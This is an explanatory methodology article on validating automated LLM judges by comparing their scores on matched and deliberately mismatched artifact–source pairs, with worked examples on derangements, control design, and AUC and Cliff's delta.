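# Validating an automated judge with matched and mismatched pairs

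## What an automated judge measures and what it means to validate it

An automated judge is a program that gives a quality score or a verdict to an artifact, such as a summary, a translation, a piece of code or a chatbot's reply. Most judges today are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The model receives the artifact, often with its source, and an instruction such as "rate from 1 to 10 how faithful this summary is to the document", and returns a number. Validating the judge means finding out what a reader can conclude from that number. One easy way to start is to score artifacts with their own sources (aligned pairs), score them again with sources they do not belong to (mismatched pairs), and measure the separation, which is how far the first set of scores lies above the second.

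Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe a judge as a function that takes an item, a criterion and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a score, a ranking or a label, perhaps with an explanation. It may handle one item at a time, two side by side or a whole list. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, define the judge as the underlying model together with the prompt template, the scoring rubric, the decoding settings, the code that extracts the verdict from the model's text, and the serving software. Under their definition, changing any of these creates a new judge, so evidence gathered for one configuration doesn't automatically carry over when a supplier updates the model.

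People use automated judges mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still call human evaluation the gold standard for open-ended tasks such as writing, but say no team can afford it for every prototype. By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in five weeks for *Reliability without Validity* (2026), at list prices between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens (word fragments).

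Researchers have adopted automated judges faster than they have validated them. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviews 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Language-model judges appeared in under 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared a judge with human ratings.

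### Constructs, proxies and the judge that always answers 7

A construct is a quality that one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as the faithfulness of a summary, as opposed to its word count. A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for a construct.

Proxies can go wrong in ways that can't be seen in the numbers alone. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of American health-care models that select patients for extra support. The construct is how much care a patient needs, but many of the models use the patient's costs instead, and people with poor access to care have lower costs for the same needs. In one such model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, although racial health disparities in the United States would lead one to expect a pattern closer to the opposite. The models may still have predicted costs well. A judge's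 score of 8 out of 10 is also a proxy, because using it assumes that the score rises and falls with faithfulness, and that assumption needs testing.

A measurement can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same score to the same input. Jacobs and Wallach mention a very unreliable measure that put the "effectiveness" of a New York teacher with 26 years' experience at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. Roughly, random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

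A judge that answers 7 whatever it receives is perfectly reliable, because its score never changes between runs, but it measures nothing. Poldrack (2020), in *Working with Data*, makes the same point with a personality test on which the researcher recodes every answer to one number. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a thermometer welded to a fixed reading.

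A judge that always picked whichever answer came first would agree with itself perfectly, and milder position bias occurs in practice. Norman and colleagues had judges choose between two answers, repeated the runs, and swapped the order of the answers. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored at least 0.95 on agreement with themselves, yet their choices departed from an even split between the two positions by 19 and 12.5 percentage points.

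Benchmarks can also hide the problem. An early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how much verdicts change with the wording of the prompt, always put the correct answer first. Most judges got a perfect consistency score, which reflected this layout rather than any judgment.

Authors in this literature use terms loosely, so it helps to check their definitions. For example, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses "reliability" as an umbrella term that includes "judgment validity". Chehbouni and colleagues find that work on judges has concentrated on reliability in the narrow sense and left validity underexplored. One plausible reason is that reliability is easier to test, since rerunning a judge requires no human labels and no decision about what the right score would have been.

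### Controls, and why breaking the pairing should lower the score

Laboratory scientists check whether an instrument works by using it on samples where they know what the result should be. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a screen for drugs that stop bacteria from forming a protective film. One sample gets no drug, so the film should grow. This is a negative control, a condition in which the effect should be absent. Another sample gets an antibiotic known to work, so no film should appear. This is a positive control, a condition in which the effect should be present. If either sample gives the wrong result, the results for the new drugs are suspect.

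For a judge of faithfulness, matched pairs serve as positive controls and mismatched pairs as negative controls. *Negative control outcomes* (2016), a piece on bias in medical trials, lists the usual ways of making a negative control, among them leaving out an essential ingredient or inactivating the supposed active one. Mismatching inactivates the active ingredient, the relation between a document and its summary, without changing the texts themselves, so their length and polish stay the same.

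Comparing matched and mismatched pairs tests whether a judge's score depends on how well an artifact fits its source. Let *s*(*a*, *d*) be the score of artifact *a* with source *d*, and suppose the score depends only on how well written the summary is and how easy the document is, so that *s*(*a*, *d*) = *f*(*a*) + *g*(*d*). Over six matched pairs, the scores add up to *f*(*a*₁) + … + *f*(*a*₆) + *g*(*d*₁) + … + *g*(*d*₆). Pairing each document with a different summary from the same set, using each summary once, only reorders these twelve terms, so the average stays the same. A judge that always answers 7 is a special case. If the average falls by more than run-to-run noise, something in the score depends on artifact and source jointly.

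Faithfulness is a relation between a summary and its document, so a judge that measures it must give lower scores when summaries are paired with the wrong documents. A judge whose scores don't fall is not measuring faithfulness. A drop is weaker evidence that the judge does measure it, because a program that counted shared words would also produce one. This reasoning applies only to constructs that involve the source. Grammar doesn't, so a drop in a judge's grammar scores when the summaries were swapped would be evidence against the validity of those scores.

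Neither control is enough alone. A judge that gives everything a 1 gets every mismatched pair right. Usami and colleagues found a less extreme case with judges that compare two answers. As a negative control, they showed each judge the same answer twice, so the correct verdict was a tie. Under a strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B declared a tie in all 102 tasks. On the positive control, which paired a good answer with a worse one, the same model and prompt chose the better answer only 58.8% of the time.

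Mismatched pairs can also check the smaller parts of an evaluation. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) uses an automated matcher to decide whether a judge's written complaint refers to an error already marked in the text. The matcher might have credited any complaint of roughly the right kind. To test this, the researchers paired complaints with errors from other items, and the matcher credited 0 of 298 pairs on one data set and 3 of 300 on another.

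### Where the reasoning comes from

Psychologists worked most of this out in the 1950s, for tests of intelligence and personality. Before then, the common view was that a test is valid for whatever it correlates with, as J. P. Guilford put it in 1946 (quoted in *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*). This works when there is a trustworthy outcome to correlate with, but there isn't one for anxiety or hostility.

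Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed a way to validate a test when no fully adequate criterion exists to compare it against. A construct implies expectations about how it relates to other things, including how groups should differ, and the tester can check those expectations. For example, Thurstone and Chave had built a scale for attitudes toward the church and showed that church members and people who stayed away scored differently on it. Going to church is not the same as the attitude, but Cronbach and Meehl argued that the scale would have been in serious doubt if the two groups had scored alike. Methodologists now call this a known-groups comparison. The test with matched and mismatched pairs is also a known-groups comparison, and a convenient one because the experimenter makes the groups.

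Cronbach and Meehl also warned that a result can be too good. They would have distrusted an intelligence item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, because real groups overlap. For a judge, the warning applies mostly to the aligned pairs. Mismatched pairs should all score low, since a summary of a different document can hardly be faithful. Aligned summaries can be good or bad, so their scores should vary. A judge that gave every aligned pair a 10 and every mismatched pair a 1 would separate the groups perfectly but fail to distinguish good aligned summaries from bad ones.

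Their paper also bears on how much authority human ratings should have. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with the sense of touch, and later came to trust the thermometer over the hand. A criterion can turn out to be worse than the test it was used to validate. So a disagreement between a judge and a human rater doesn't by itself show which of them is wrong, though a new judge with no other evidence behind it shouldn't be presumed right.

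*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Running an automated judge twice tests its reliability, while comparing it with a careful human reader comes much closer to testing its validity.

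They also insisted that a measure should *not* agree with measures of other things. One of their examples is the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike had noticed in 1920. Ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices, which is implausibly high. A faithfulness score that rises with the fluency of the prose would have the same defect.

Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas into machine learning, where, they argued, people tend to confuse a construct with the procedure for measuring it. They divide construct validity into seven aspects: whether scores look plausible, cover the whole construct, agree with other measures of it, differ from measures of other constructs, predict related facts, and support known hypotheses, and what happens when people use them. The matched and mismatched test probably fits best under known hypotheses, since we already know that a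 summary suits its own document better than a random document. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, so no single test of this sort makes a judge "valid".

### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim one can make for a judge is that it responds to the pairing, scoring aligned pairs higher than mismatched ones. Statistics such as AUC and Cliff's delta measure this by comparing each aligned pair's score with each mismatched pair's score.

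A stronger claim is that the judge ranks real artifacts by quality as people do. Testing this means pairing every summary with its own document and checking whether the judge prefers the summaries that human readers prefer. A judge that can tell matched from mismatched pairs may still fail this test, because swapping a document is a far bigger change than, for example, deleting a hedge. Chen and colleagues used small edits of that kind to test seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Edits that should have left the verdict alone did so 94.5% of the time, but edits that should have changed it did so only 31.9% of the time.

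*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) studies a closer parallel, the task of deciding whether two database entries describe the same thing. Two human annotators gave matching pairs an average score of 9.8 and non-matching pairs 1.9. When the prompts revealed the correct label, the judges' scores correlated well with the human scores on non-matching pairs (0.78 to 0.87) but poorly on matching pairs (0.23 to 0.41). Some of that gap may arise because the annotators scored nearly all the matching pairs near the top of the scale, leaving few differences for the judges to reproduce. A single correlation over both sets would still have hidden the gap.

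The strongest claim is that the score can support a given decision, such as discarding every summary that scores below 5 or choosing between two summarization systems. Later work on testing made the use of scores central to validity. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity must cover the use of scores as well as their meaning, and the professional testing standards that Bandalos (2018) quotes in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* define validity in terms of proposed uses. Usami and colleagues give a reason to specify the decision. One of their judges passed both overall thresholds on 485 tasks, but on the subset about following precise instructions, under the strict prompt, it agreed with the benchmark's preferred answer in only 58 of 154 cases.

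The evidence needed to validate a judge depends on how the judge will be used. Evidence that it distinguishes matched from mismatched pairs may be enough if its job is to catch summaries filed under the wrong document, but using its scores to set writers' pay would require much more.

### A small invented example

Suppose six documents each have a summary. A judge and human readers score each summary from 1 to 10 for faithfulness to its own document. They then score each summary against the next document, so summary 1 goes with document 2, and summary 6 goes with document 1. The scores are invented.

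| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, aligned | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Judge, mismatched | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Human, aligned | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Human, mismatched | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The two judge rows are enough to test whether the judge responds to the pairing. To test whether it ranks the summaries as people do, we compare its aligned row with the human aligned row. The table can't show whether the scores can support a decision, because that also depends on what someone plans to do with them and the consequences of a mistake.

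## Building the aligned and mismatched pairs

For the six invented summaries, this step only involves moving each summary to the next document and scoring it again. With real items, more can go wrong, and many of the mistakes produce scores that look normal. The steps below are in the order one would do them.

### Choosing the items and checking the aligned pairs

The items should come from the kind of material the judge will handle in practice. A judge meant for insurance reports should be tested on insurance reports, because a good result on news articles is weak evidence that it will judge insurance reports well. The test set should exclude items that someone looked at while writing the judge's prompt.

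Sampling items in their natural proportions can leave too few of the rare types to examine. Xiao (2026), in *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, needed 400 test programs for a model that writes computer-aided design (CAD) code. The programs fell into eleven types, so Xiao drew at least fifteen of each, or all of them where fewer existed. This gives rare types enough items to examine, but the overall average then describes a balanced mixture that doesn't occur in practice. Xiao therefore also computed the average with each type weighted by its natural frequency, and someone validating a judge can do the same.

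A person then has to confirm that the aligned pairs are aligned, meaning only that each artifact belongs to its source, so a poor summary of the right document stays in. Data sets can contain more bad pairs than one might expect. Mastropaolo, Ciniselli and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques*, used a data set that treats the first sentence of a Java method's documentation as its summary. Two of its authors read 100 of these sentences and found that 95 were summaries. Xiao's reference programs were much worse. Each came with a list of intended features, such as a circular profile, and 156 of the 400 programs showed none of them, 129 because the program didn't run. A judge that gave such pairs low scores would be right but would appear inaccurate.

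The check on the pairs must not depend on the judge under test, because dropping the aligned pairs that the judge scores low leaves only pairs it scores high, however bad the judge is.

### Reassigning the artifacts

Each source now needs an artifact from some other item. Drawing a summary at random for each document, independently of the other draws, can return the document's own summary. With *n* items, this happens with probability 1/*n* on each draw, so on average one "mismatched" pair is really aligned, whatever the size of the set. For six documents, the chance that none of them gets its own summary is (5/6)⁶, or about 33%.

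Independent draws also repeat some summaries and, on average, leave out two of the six. This undermines the earlier argument that a judge must give both sets the same average if its score is the sum of one part for the summary and one part for the document. That argument holds only if every summary appears exactly once in each set.

Shuffling the whole list removes the repetition but, on average, leaves one summary in its original place. Only 265 of the 720 ways to order six summaries, or 37%, move every summary.

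One pair left matched after shuffling hardly matters among a thousand, but the problem is serious in small sets and in large sets shuffled in small groups. Suppose a researcher sorts 100 documents into 20 topics of five and shuffles the summaries within each topic. On average, one summary per topic will stay with its own document, so about 20 of the 100 intended negative controls will be positive controls, and even a perfect judge will score them high.

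What the test needs is a derangement, a reshuffling in which no artifact stays with its own source. One can get it by shuffling again and again until every summary has moved, which takes fewer than three attempts on average. Sattolo's algorithm, which Sandra Sattolo published in 1986, always succeeds in one pass. It starts with every summary at its own document and works from the last document back to the second. At document *i*, it picks a random earlier document *j*, from 1 to *i* − 1, and swaps the summaries at *i* and *j*. Here is one run on the six items:

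| Document *i* | Choices for *j* | *j* drawn | Summaries now at documents 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 6 | 1 to 5 | 2 | 1, 6, 3, 4, 5, 2 |
| 5 | 1 to 4 | 4 | 1, 6, 3, 5, 4, 2 |
| 4 | 1 to 3 | 1 | 5, 6, 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 2 | 5, 3, 6, 1, 4, 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3, 5, 6, 1, 4, 2 |

The standard shuffle differs only in letting *j* equal *i*, so a summary can stay with its own document. Sattolo's version prevents this. When the algorithm reaches document *i*, summary *i* is either still there or already in its final place at a later document. The swap brings in a summary from an earlier position, which can't be summary *i*, and the algorithm never changes document *i* again. Document 1 loses its own summary in the last swap at the latest.

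The result is also a single cycle. In the last row, document 1 has summary 3, document 3 has summary 6, document 6 has summary 2, document 2 has summary 5, document 5 has summary 4, and document 4 has summary 1, which closes the loop after all six documents. Of the 265 derangements of six items, 120 are single cycles, and the algorithm produces each of these 120 with equal probability. If the draws had been 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the result would have been the pairing in the invented table, where each summary goes to the next document.

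The single cycle is useful when one mismatched score per document isn't enough. Moving every summary another step along the loop gives a second derangement, and five rounds give all 30 possible mismatched pairs once each. A derangement made of three two-way swaps would return every summary to its own document in the second round.

Fixing the random seed and saving the list of pairs is useful, particularly for comparing judges. If two judges are given different mismatches, one may do better just because its mismatches were easier. Xiao compared two models by giving both wrong "headers", short lines that state a part's intended features, each taken from another program. The wrong headers were assigned to programs by one fixed plan, and the analysis script confirmed that both models had received identical text at every position before it computed any result.

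### Accidental matches, hidden labels and one pipeline

A derangement guarantees that each artifact comes from a different item, but not that it is wrong for its new source. Xiao's headers could name only five features, and between 8.8% and 9.7% of the headers that moved to another training program were still correct for it. Summaries vary much more, but a summary of one report on a football match could easily fit another report on the same match.

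Someone should therefore read the new pairs, or at least those whose sources look alike, and reassign any that fit. This has to happen before the judge scores anything. In the invented table, the judge gives summary 6 a 5 with document 1 but a 4 with its own document. The human readers gave the pairing with document 1 a 2, so the judge is probably wrong, and the pair has to stay rather than be dropped as an accidental match.

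Nothing except the texts should reveal to the judge or the human raters which set a pair belongs to. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026), a paper on false positives in science, mentions Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious movements. An automated judge could respond to cues such as a file name like "mismatch_06" or an extra instruction that only one set gets. Neutral identifiers and a single random order for both sets remove most of these cues. Human raters also shouldn't see a summary's two pairings one after the other. It's fine if they recognize from the texts that a summary about a flood doesn't belong to a report on football.

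Both sets then go through the same prompt, model version, settings and software, because small technical differences can matter. Xiao found that running the same prompts in batches of 8 and then of 32 gave identical output only 78% of the time, apparently because of the padding that makes prompts in a batch equally long. Only 2 of 64 scores changed, but it's easy to avoid the problem by mixing aligned and mismatched pairs in the same batches.

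Failed runs are probably a bigger risk. A judge that receives the wrong document may write "this summary seems to be about something else" and give no number. If the software discards answers it can't parse, it will lose some of the clearest negatives. The report should state how many pairs dropped out of each set.

### Which mismatch to use

So far, the mismatched artifact has come from any other item. It can be chosen in at least three other ways, and a drop in score means something different for each.

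| Mismatched artifact | What a fall in score rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| From any other item | The judge looks only at the artifact, or only at the source | It may just match topics |
| From an item of the same topic and similar length | It just matches broad topics or lengths | It may match names and figures without following the claims |
| The previous version of the same artifact | It accepts anything from the right project or author | It may react to one conspicuous change, such as a new date |
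| The right artifact with parts deleted | It gives full marks to any fragment of the right artifact | It may react to the shorter length or the damage |

An unrelated item is the easiest mismatch to build and the best one to start with. If it doesn't lower the scores, there is no point in trying subtler mismatches. But this test is easy to pass. Kamitani and Shirakawa discuss the same weakness in research that uses brain activity to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at. Researchers often test whether the reconstruction resembles the true picture more than it resembles another one. If the other picture belongs to a different category, the reconstruction may pass on brightness alone, so they recommend choosing one from the same category.

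For summaries, this means grouping the documents by topic and length and running Sattolo's algorithm within each group, which needs at least two documents. This produces more accidental matches, because the more similar two documents are, the more of one's summary will be true of the other. Someone then has to do more reading to catch them before the scoring.

Building a mismatched pair from the previous version of an artifact keeps topic, author and vocabulary nearly constant. For code, the previous version is the program before the change that the specification describes. For a report with two drafts, it is the summary of the first draft, scored against the second. But the old version may still be a good match. If the second draft only corrected spelling, the old summary deserves the same score as the new one.

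Whether partial deletion works as a negative control depends even more on what the judge is supposed to measure. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, damages a good answer and labels the original as better. It notes that this label is valid only if the damage strictly lowers the quality. But deleting half the sentences of a faithful summary usually leaves a shorter summary that is still faithful. A faithfulness judge is then right to keep its score high, so the deletion is a good negative control for a completeness judge but not for a faithfulness judge. Later sections discuss how deletion can leave traces that a judge picks up instead of the missing content, and how varying the amount deleted can test whether a judge detects finer differences.

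### Three controls on the same graders

*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) used three of these four mismatches on the same graders. The AfterVibe system, developed at Meta, reads a developer's coding session with an AI assistant and writes a specification of what the code should do. To test the specification, a second AI agent rebuilds the code from it alone, and automated graders check the result.

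One grader is a language model that answers yes-or-no questions ("verification conditions" in the paper) about the code's behavior, such as whether a cleanup tool counts a failed read separately from a failed delete. The other grader runs test commands taken from the session. Each task averages 10.5 conditions and 1.5 commands.

In the controls, every task kept its own conditions and commands, and only the code changed. For the partial version, a language model removed about half of the blocks of changed lines. For the unrelated version, Paltenghi and Chandra used Sattolo's algorithm to give each task another task's finished code.

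| Code | Tasks | Passed the conditions | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own code | 72 | 100% | 100% |
| About half the change removed | 66 | 47.0% | 42.4% |
| Before the change | 69 | 0% | 58.0% |
| Another task's code | 70 | 1.4% | 51.4% |

The grader based on conditions passed only 1 of 70 tasks when given another task's code. The grader based on tests passed 36 of the 70, because many of its commands, such as "build the target", already existed before the change and succeed on any code that compiles. The prompt that extracts the commands asks for build commands if the developer used them as checks. Such a command can show only that the code isn't broken, not that it does what the task required.

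The test-based grader also passed fewer tasks with half the change than with none of it, probably because removing half of a change can leave code that refers to missing parts and no longer compiles, whereas the old code compiled. If so, the fall to 42.4% has little to do with missing functions, and someone who ran only this control would think the grader much better than it is.

This affects the final score, which gives up to 3 points for tests, 2 for conditions and 1 for a third grader that compares the rebuilt code with the original as a whole. So on about half the tasks, another task's code would earn 3 of the 6 points from the tests alone. Paltenghi and Chandra report that their main comparison, between AfterVibe's specifications and the developers' own descriptions, has the same result under other weights. The absolute scores, such as the average of 5.06 for code rebuilt from AfterVibe's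 specifications, are harder to interpret. The controls didn't cover the third grader.

The study began with 122 sessions. Technical failures removed 41, and both graders reached a verdict on the other 81. Nine of those failed at least one grader, although their code had passed the company's own checks and gone into use. Paltenghi and Chandra traced the nine failures to problems in the grading, such as commands that needed software missing from the test environment, and kept the remaining 72. The 100% in the first row therefore results from this selection, as they state. The figure of 72 out of 81, or 88.9%, is more informative because anyone who uses both graders on new tasks should expect some correct code to fail.

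The percentages also count whole tasks rather than individual conditions. Code written for another task could satisfy several of a task's ten or so conditions and still fail overall, yet the final score gives credit for the fraction satisfied. So the 1.4% shows that mismatched code almost never passes, but not how much partial credit it gets. Two of the 72 tasks are missing from that row, but even if both had passed, the rate would be only 3 in 72, or about 4%.

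The 0% for the old code may have been a little too easy to get. The published prompt has the grader inspect the changes made since the last commit (the last saved state of the code). If the control used that prompt as written, the grader may have found no changes and could have reached the right answer without reading any code. The result for unrelated code is more convincing if, as seems likely, the grader had real changes to read in that case.

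### Putting the whole analysis through the control

Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that a negative control has to pass through everything the real data passed through, including the steps where researchers choose what to report. Their reasoning starts from a standard measure of evidence, the likelihood ratio. Let *T* be the event that a claim is true and *C* the event that the result looks convincing. Then

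Λ = P(*C* | *T*) / P(*C* | not *T*).

If convincing results are as common when the claim is false as when it is true, Λ is 1, and seeing one shouldn't change anyone's mind. The numerator is usually close to 1 in good studies, so most of the difference between strong and weak evidence comes from the denominator, which a negative control can measure.

In AfterVibe, for example, a task's own code passed the conditions 100% of the time and another task's code passed 1.4% of the time, so a pass is about 70 times as likely with the right code. For the tests, the ratio is about 1.9. Both ratios are somewhat inflated because the 100% came from the selection of tasks.

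Reporting only the best of several analyses increases the denominator of Λ, the chance that a false claim looks convincing. Suppose a single analysis looks convincing 90% of the time when the claim is true and 2% of the time when it is false, so Λ is 45. If researchers try 20 independent analyses of a false claim, the chance that at least one looks convincing is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the numerator stays at 90%, Λ falls to 2.7. With 35 analyses, a false claim is more likely than not to look convincing in at least one.

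People who build judges make many such attempts as they try different prompts, models and rating scales and decide which items to leave out. For example, a team might test 20 prompts on the same 100 documents, keep the one with the largest separation, and report that separation. The team would have run a control on the winning prompt but not on the search that found it. Kamitani and Shirakawa call this kind of control shallow. The 20 prompts would probably give similar scores, so the inflation would be smaller than in the calculation above, but it's hard to know by how much.

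Their remedy is to run the same procedure, including the selection rule, on independent data. For a judge, the simplest approach is to choose the prompt on one set of items, freeze it, and build new aligned and mismatched pairs from unused items. The separation on the new pairs is the one to report. Correcting for the number of attempts is a partial substitute, but it doesn't help if the test items influenced the prompt.

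Kamitani and Shirakawa also concede that a clean control is sometimes impossible, because one can't always remove the thing of interest without changing something else. They suggest using several imperfect controls and checking whether they agree, which is a good reason to run more than one kind of mismatch. A report should always name the control, because the denominator depends on it. Separation from unrelated documents is a different result from separation from documents on the same topic.

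### Faults in the controls and how they show

Duplicates make a judge look worse than it is. If two documents are near copies, a summary of one also fits the other, so the judge correctly gives the mismatched pair a high score. A sign of this problem is a handful of mismatched pairs that score as well as the aligned ones. Duplicates can be surprisingly common. After Xiao removed CAD programs that overlapped with the training data, 9,442 remained, but only 4,641 of them were distinct because many separate design records had turned into identical code. The check for duplicates should therefore compare the texts that the judge reads, not the database records behind them.

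Software can do much of this checking. *JudgeSense* runs 32 automatic checks on its data and does not build a new version if they find, for example, duplicate content, contradictory labels, or lengths that predict the answer too often. A check that can't read its data counts as a failure, so that a broken check isn't mistaken for one that found no problems.

Labels that leak into the prompt make a judge look better than it is. The usual sign is near-perfect separation, even on difficult mismatches. One can check for this by blanking out the documents and leaving the rest of each prompt unchanged. Both sets then contain the same summaries with no documents, so their average scores should be equal apart from run-to-run noise. If the aligned set still scores higher, the judge is using something other than the documents.

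A judge can also have been trained on the same kind of negatives that the test uses, as was normal for an earlier generation of metrics. Mastropaolo and colleagues trained SIDE, which scores how well a summary fits a Java method, on 164,923 triplets. Each contained a method, its own summary, and a random summary from another method, and the training lowered the random summary's score. *CodeCSE* (Varkey, Jiang and Huang, 2024) used the same approach with more negatives per function. In a batch of *n* functions with their comments, each function's own comment was the positive example and the other *n* − 1 comments were the negatives. If such a model separates matched from randomly mismatched pairs, that mostly shows that its training worked.

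Mastropaolo and colleagues were aware of this and pointed out that a bad machine-written summary is rarely about completely unrelated code. They added 61,001 triplets with harder negatives, which were comments from inside a method that describe less than a quarter of its statements. Once training began, they checked the model against random mismatches only to choose between its saved versions, and they tested SIDE itself against developers' ratings of machine-written summaries.

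Changing the kind of mismatch can reveal this fault. A judge that has only learned to spot random pairs will separate those well but do much worse when the mismatched document is on the same topic or is a previous version of the right one. A prompted language model can have a similar problem if its prompt includes a summary paired with the wrong document and given a score of 1, because the example shows the judge what a negative control looks like. Such examples should be removed from the prompt before the test, unless the judge will also have them in real use, in which case the test needs a different kind of mismatch.

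## Measuring separation with AUC and Cliff's delta

One way to measure separation is to subtract the mismatched pairs' average score from the aligned pairs' average. In the invented example, the aligned pairs average 7.0 and the mismatched pairs 2.8, a gap of 4.2 points. This gap is hard to compare between judges because one judge may use the whole scale from 1 to 10 while another rarely scores outside 6 to 9. AUC and Cliff's delta avoid this problem by using only the order of the scores. Both are calculated by comparing every aligned score with every mismatched score.

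### Wins, ties and losses

The grid for the six summaries has 36 cells, with the mismatched scores across the top in the order of the summaries. Each cell holds 1 if the aligned score is higher than the mismatched score (a win), ½ if the scores are equal (a tie) and 0 if the aligned score is lower (a loss).

| Aligned score | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1: 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
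| Summary 2: 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summary 3: 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summary 4: 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summary 5: 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summary 6: 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 |

The judge has 34 wins, 1 tie and 1 loss. With *n* aligned and *m* mismatched scores,

AUC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (*n* × *m*) = 34.5 / 36 = 0.958

delta = (wins − losses) / (*n* × *m*) = 33 / 36 = 0.917

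AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn aligned pair scores higher than a randomly drawn mismatched pair, with ties counting one half. A judge that can't tell the sets apart gets about 0.5, and one that tends to score mismatched pairs higher gets less. Cliff's delta is the probability that the aligned pair scores higher minus the probability that it scores lower, so it runs from −1 to 1. Both measures are 1 for the human ratings in the example, because the lowest aligned score, 7, is above the highest mismatched score, 2.

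Wins, ties and losses add up to *n* × *m*, so delta = 2 × AUC − 1. An AUC of 0.958, for example, gives a delta of 0.916. Reporting both therefore adds no evidence beyond reporting one.

The same count has other names. Feng and Cliff (2004), in *Monte Carlo Evaluation of Ordinal d with Improved Confidence Interval*, trace delta to a 1993 paper by Cliff, though they note that statistics textbooks had discussed the measure before. Vargha and Delaney (2000), in *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics*, started from an index that McGraw and Wong introduced in 1992 for normal distributions. Their version, A, is the probability of a higher score plus half the probability of a tie, which is the AUC. Metsämuuronen shows that A and delta are both special cases of an older correlation measure, Somers' D. Agreement among these measures is therefore not a finding,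 because they are all computed from the same count.

The total of all the cells, here 34.5, is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which is used in a standard test of whether one group tends to score higher than another. So AUC = U / (*n* × *m*). Software usually computes U without building the grid. It ranks all 12 scores from lowest to highest, gives tied scores their average rank, and adds up the ranks of the aligned pairs to get 55.5. It then subtracts 21, the lowest total that six ranks can have, which leaves 34.5.

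AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). The curve plots the share of aligned pairs that reach a cut-off against the share of mismatched pairs that reach it, for every cut-off. In the example, five of the six aligned pairs and no mismatched pairs reach a cut-off of 6. Lowering the cut-off to 5 adds one mismatched pair, and lowering it to 4 adds the last aligned pair and a second mismatched pair. The area under the line through these points is again 0.958.

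Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists and stressed that it holds whatever the shape of the two distributions. In their example, one reader rated 109 brain scans from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Comparing each of the 51 abnormal scans with each of the 58 normal ones gives 2,958 pairs, and the AUC was 0.893. Because the scale had only five levels, 310 of those pairs were ties. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911, and Hanley and McNeil attributed the difference to the coarse scale. So two judges with different numbers of possible scores may differ slightly in AUC for that reason alone.

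The coarsest scale is a yes-or-no verdict, for which delta is the share of aligned pairs the judge accepts minus the share of mismatched pairs it accepts. AfterVibe's condition-based grader passed 100% of tasks when paired with their own code and 1.4% when paired with another task's code, so its delta is 0.986. The test-based grader passed 100% and 51.4%, for a delta of 0.486 and an AUC of 0.743.

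### Pooled and within-item comparisons

Most of the grid compares scores from different items. Only the diagonal from top left to bottom right compares a summary's aligned score with its own mismatched score. The aligned score is higher in five of these six comparisons, which gives a within-item result of 0.833, compared with the pooled AUC of 0.958. The exception is summary 6, which got a 4 with its own document and a 5 with the wrong one.

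The pooled figure is higher here because summary 6 costs the judge one of the six within-item comparisons but only 1.5 of the 36 pooled ones. Its 4 still beats most of the other summaries' mismatched scores. The gap can also go the other way. Suppose four items have these invented scores:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Mismatched | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The judge scores the aligned pair one point higher for every item, so the within-item result is 4 out of 4, or 1.0. In the pooled grid, the aligned score of 3 is higher than one mismatched score, the 5 is higher than two, the 7 is higher than three and the 9 is higher than four. That makes 10 wins out of 16, which gives an AUC of 0.625 and a Cliff's delta of only 0.25.

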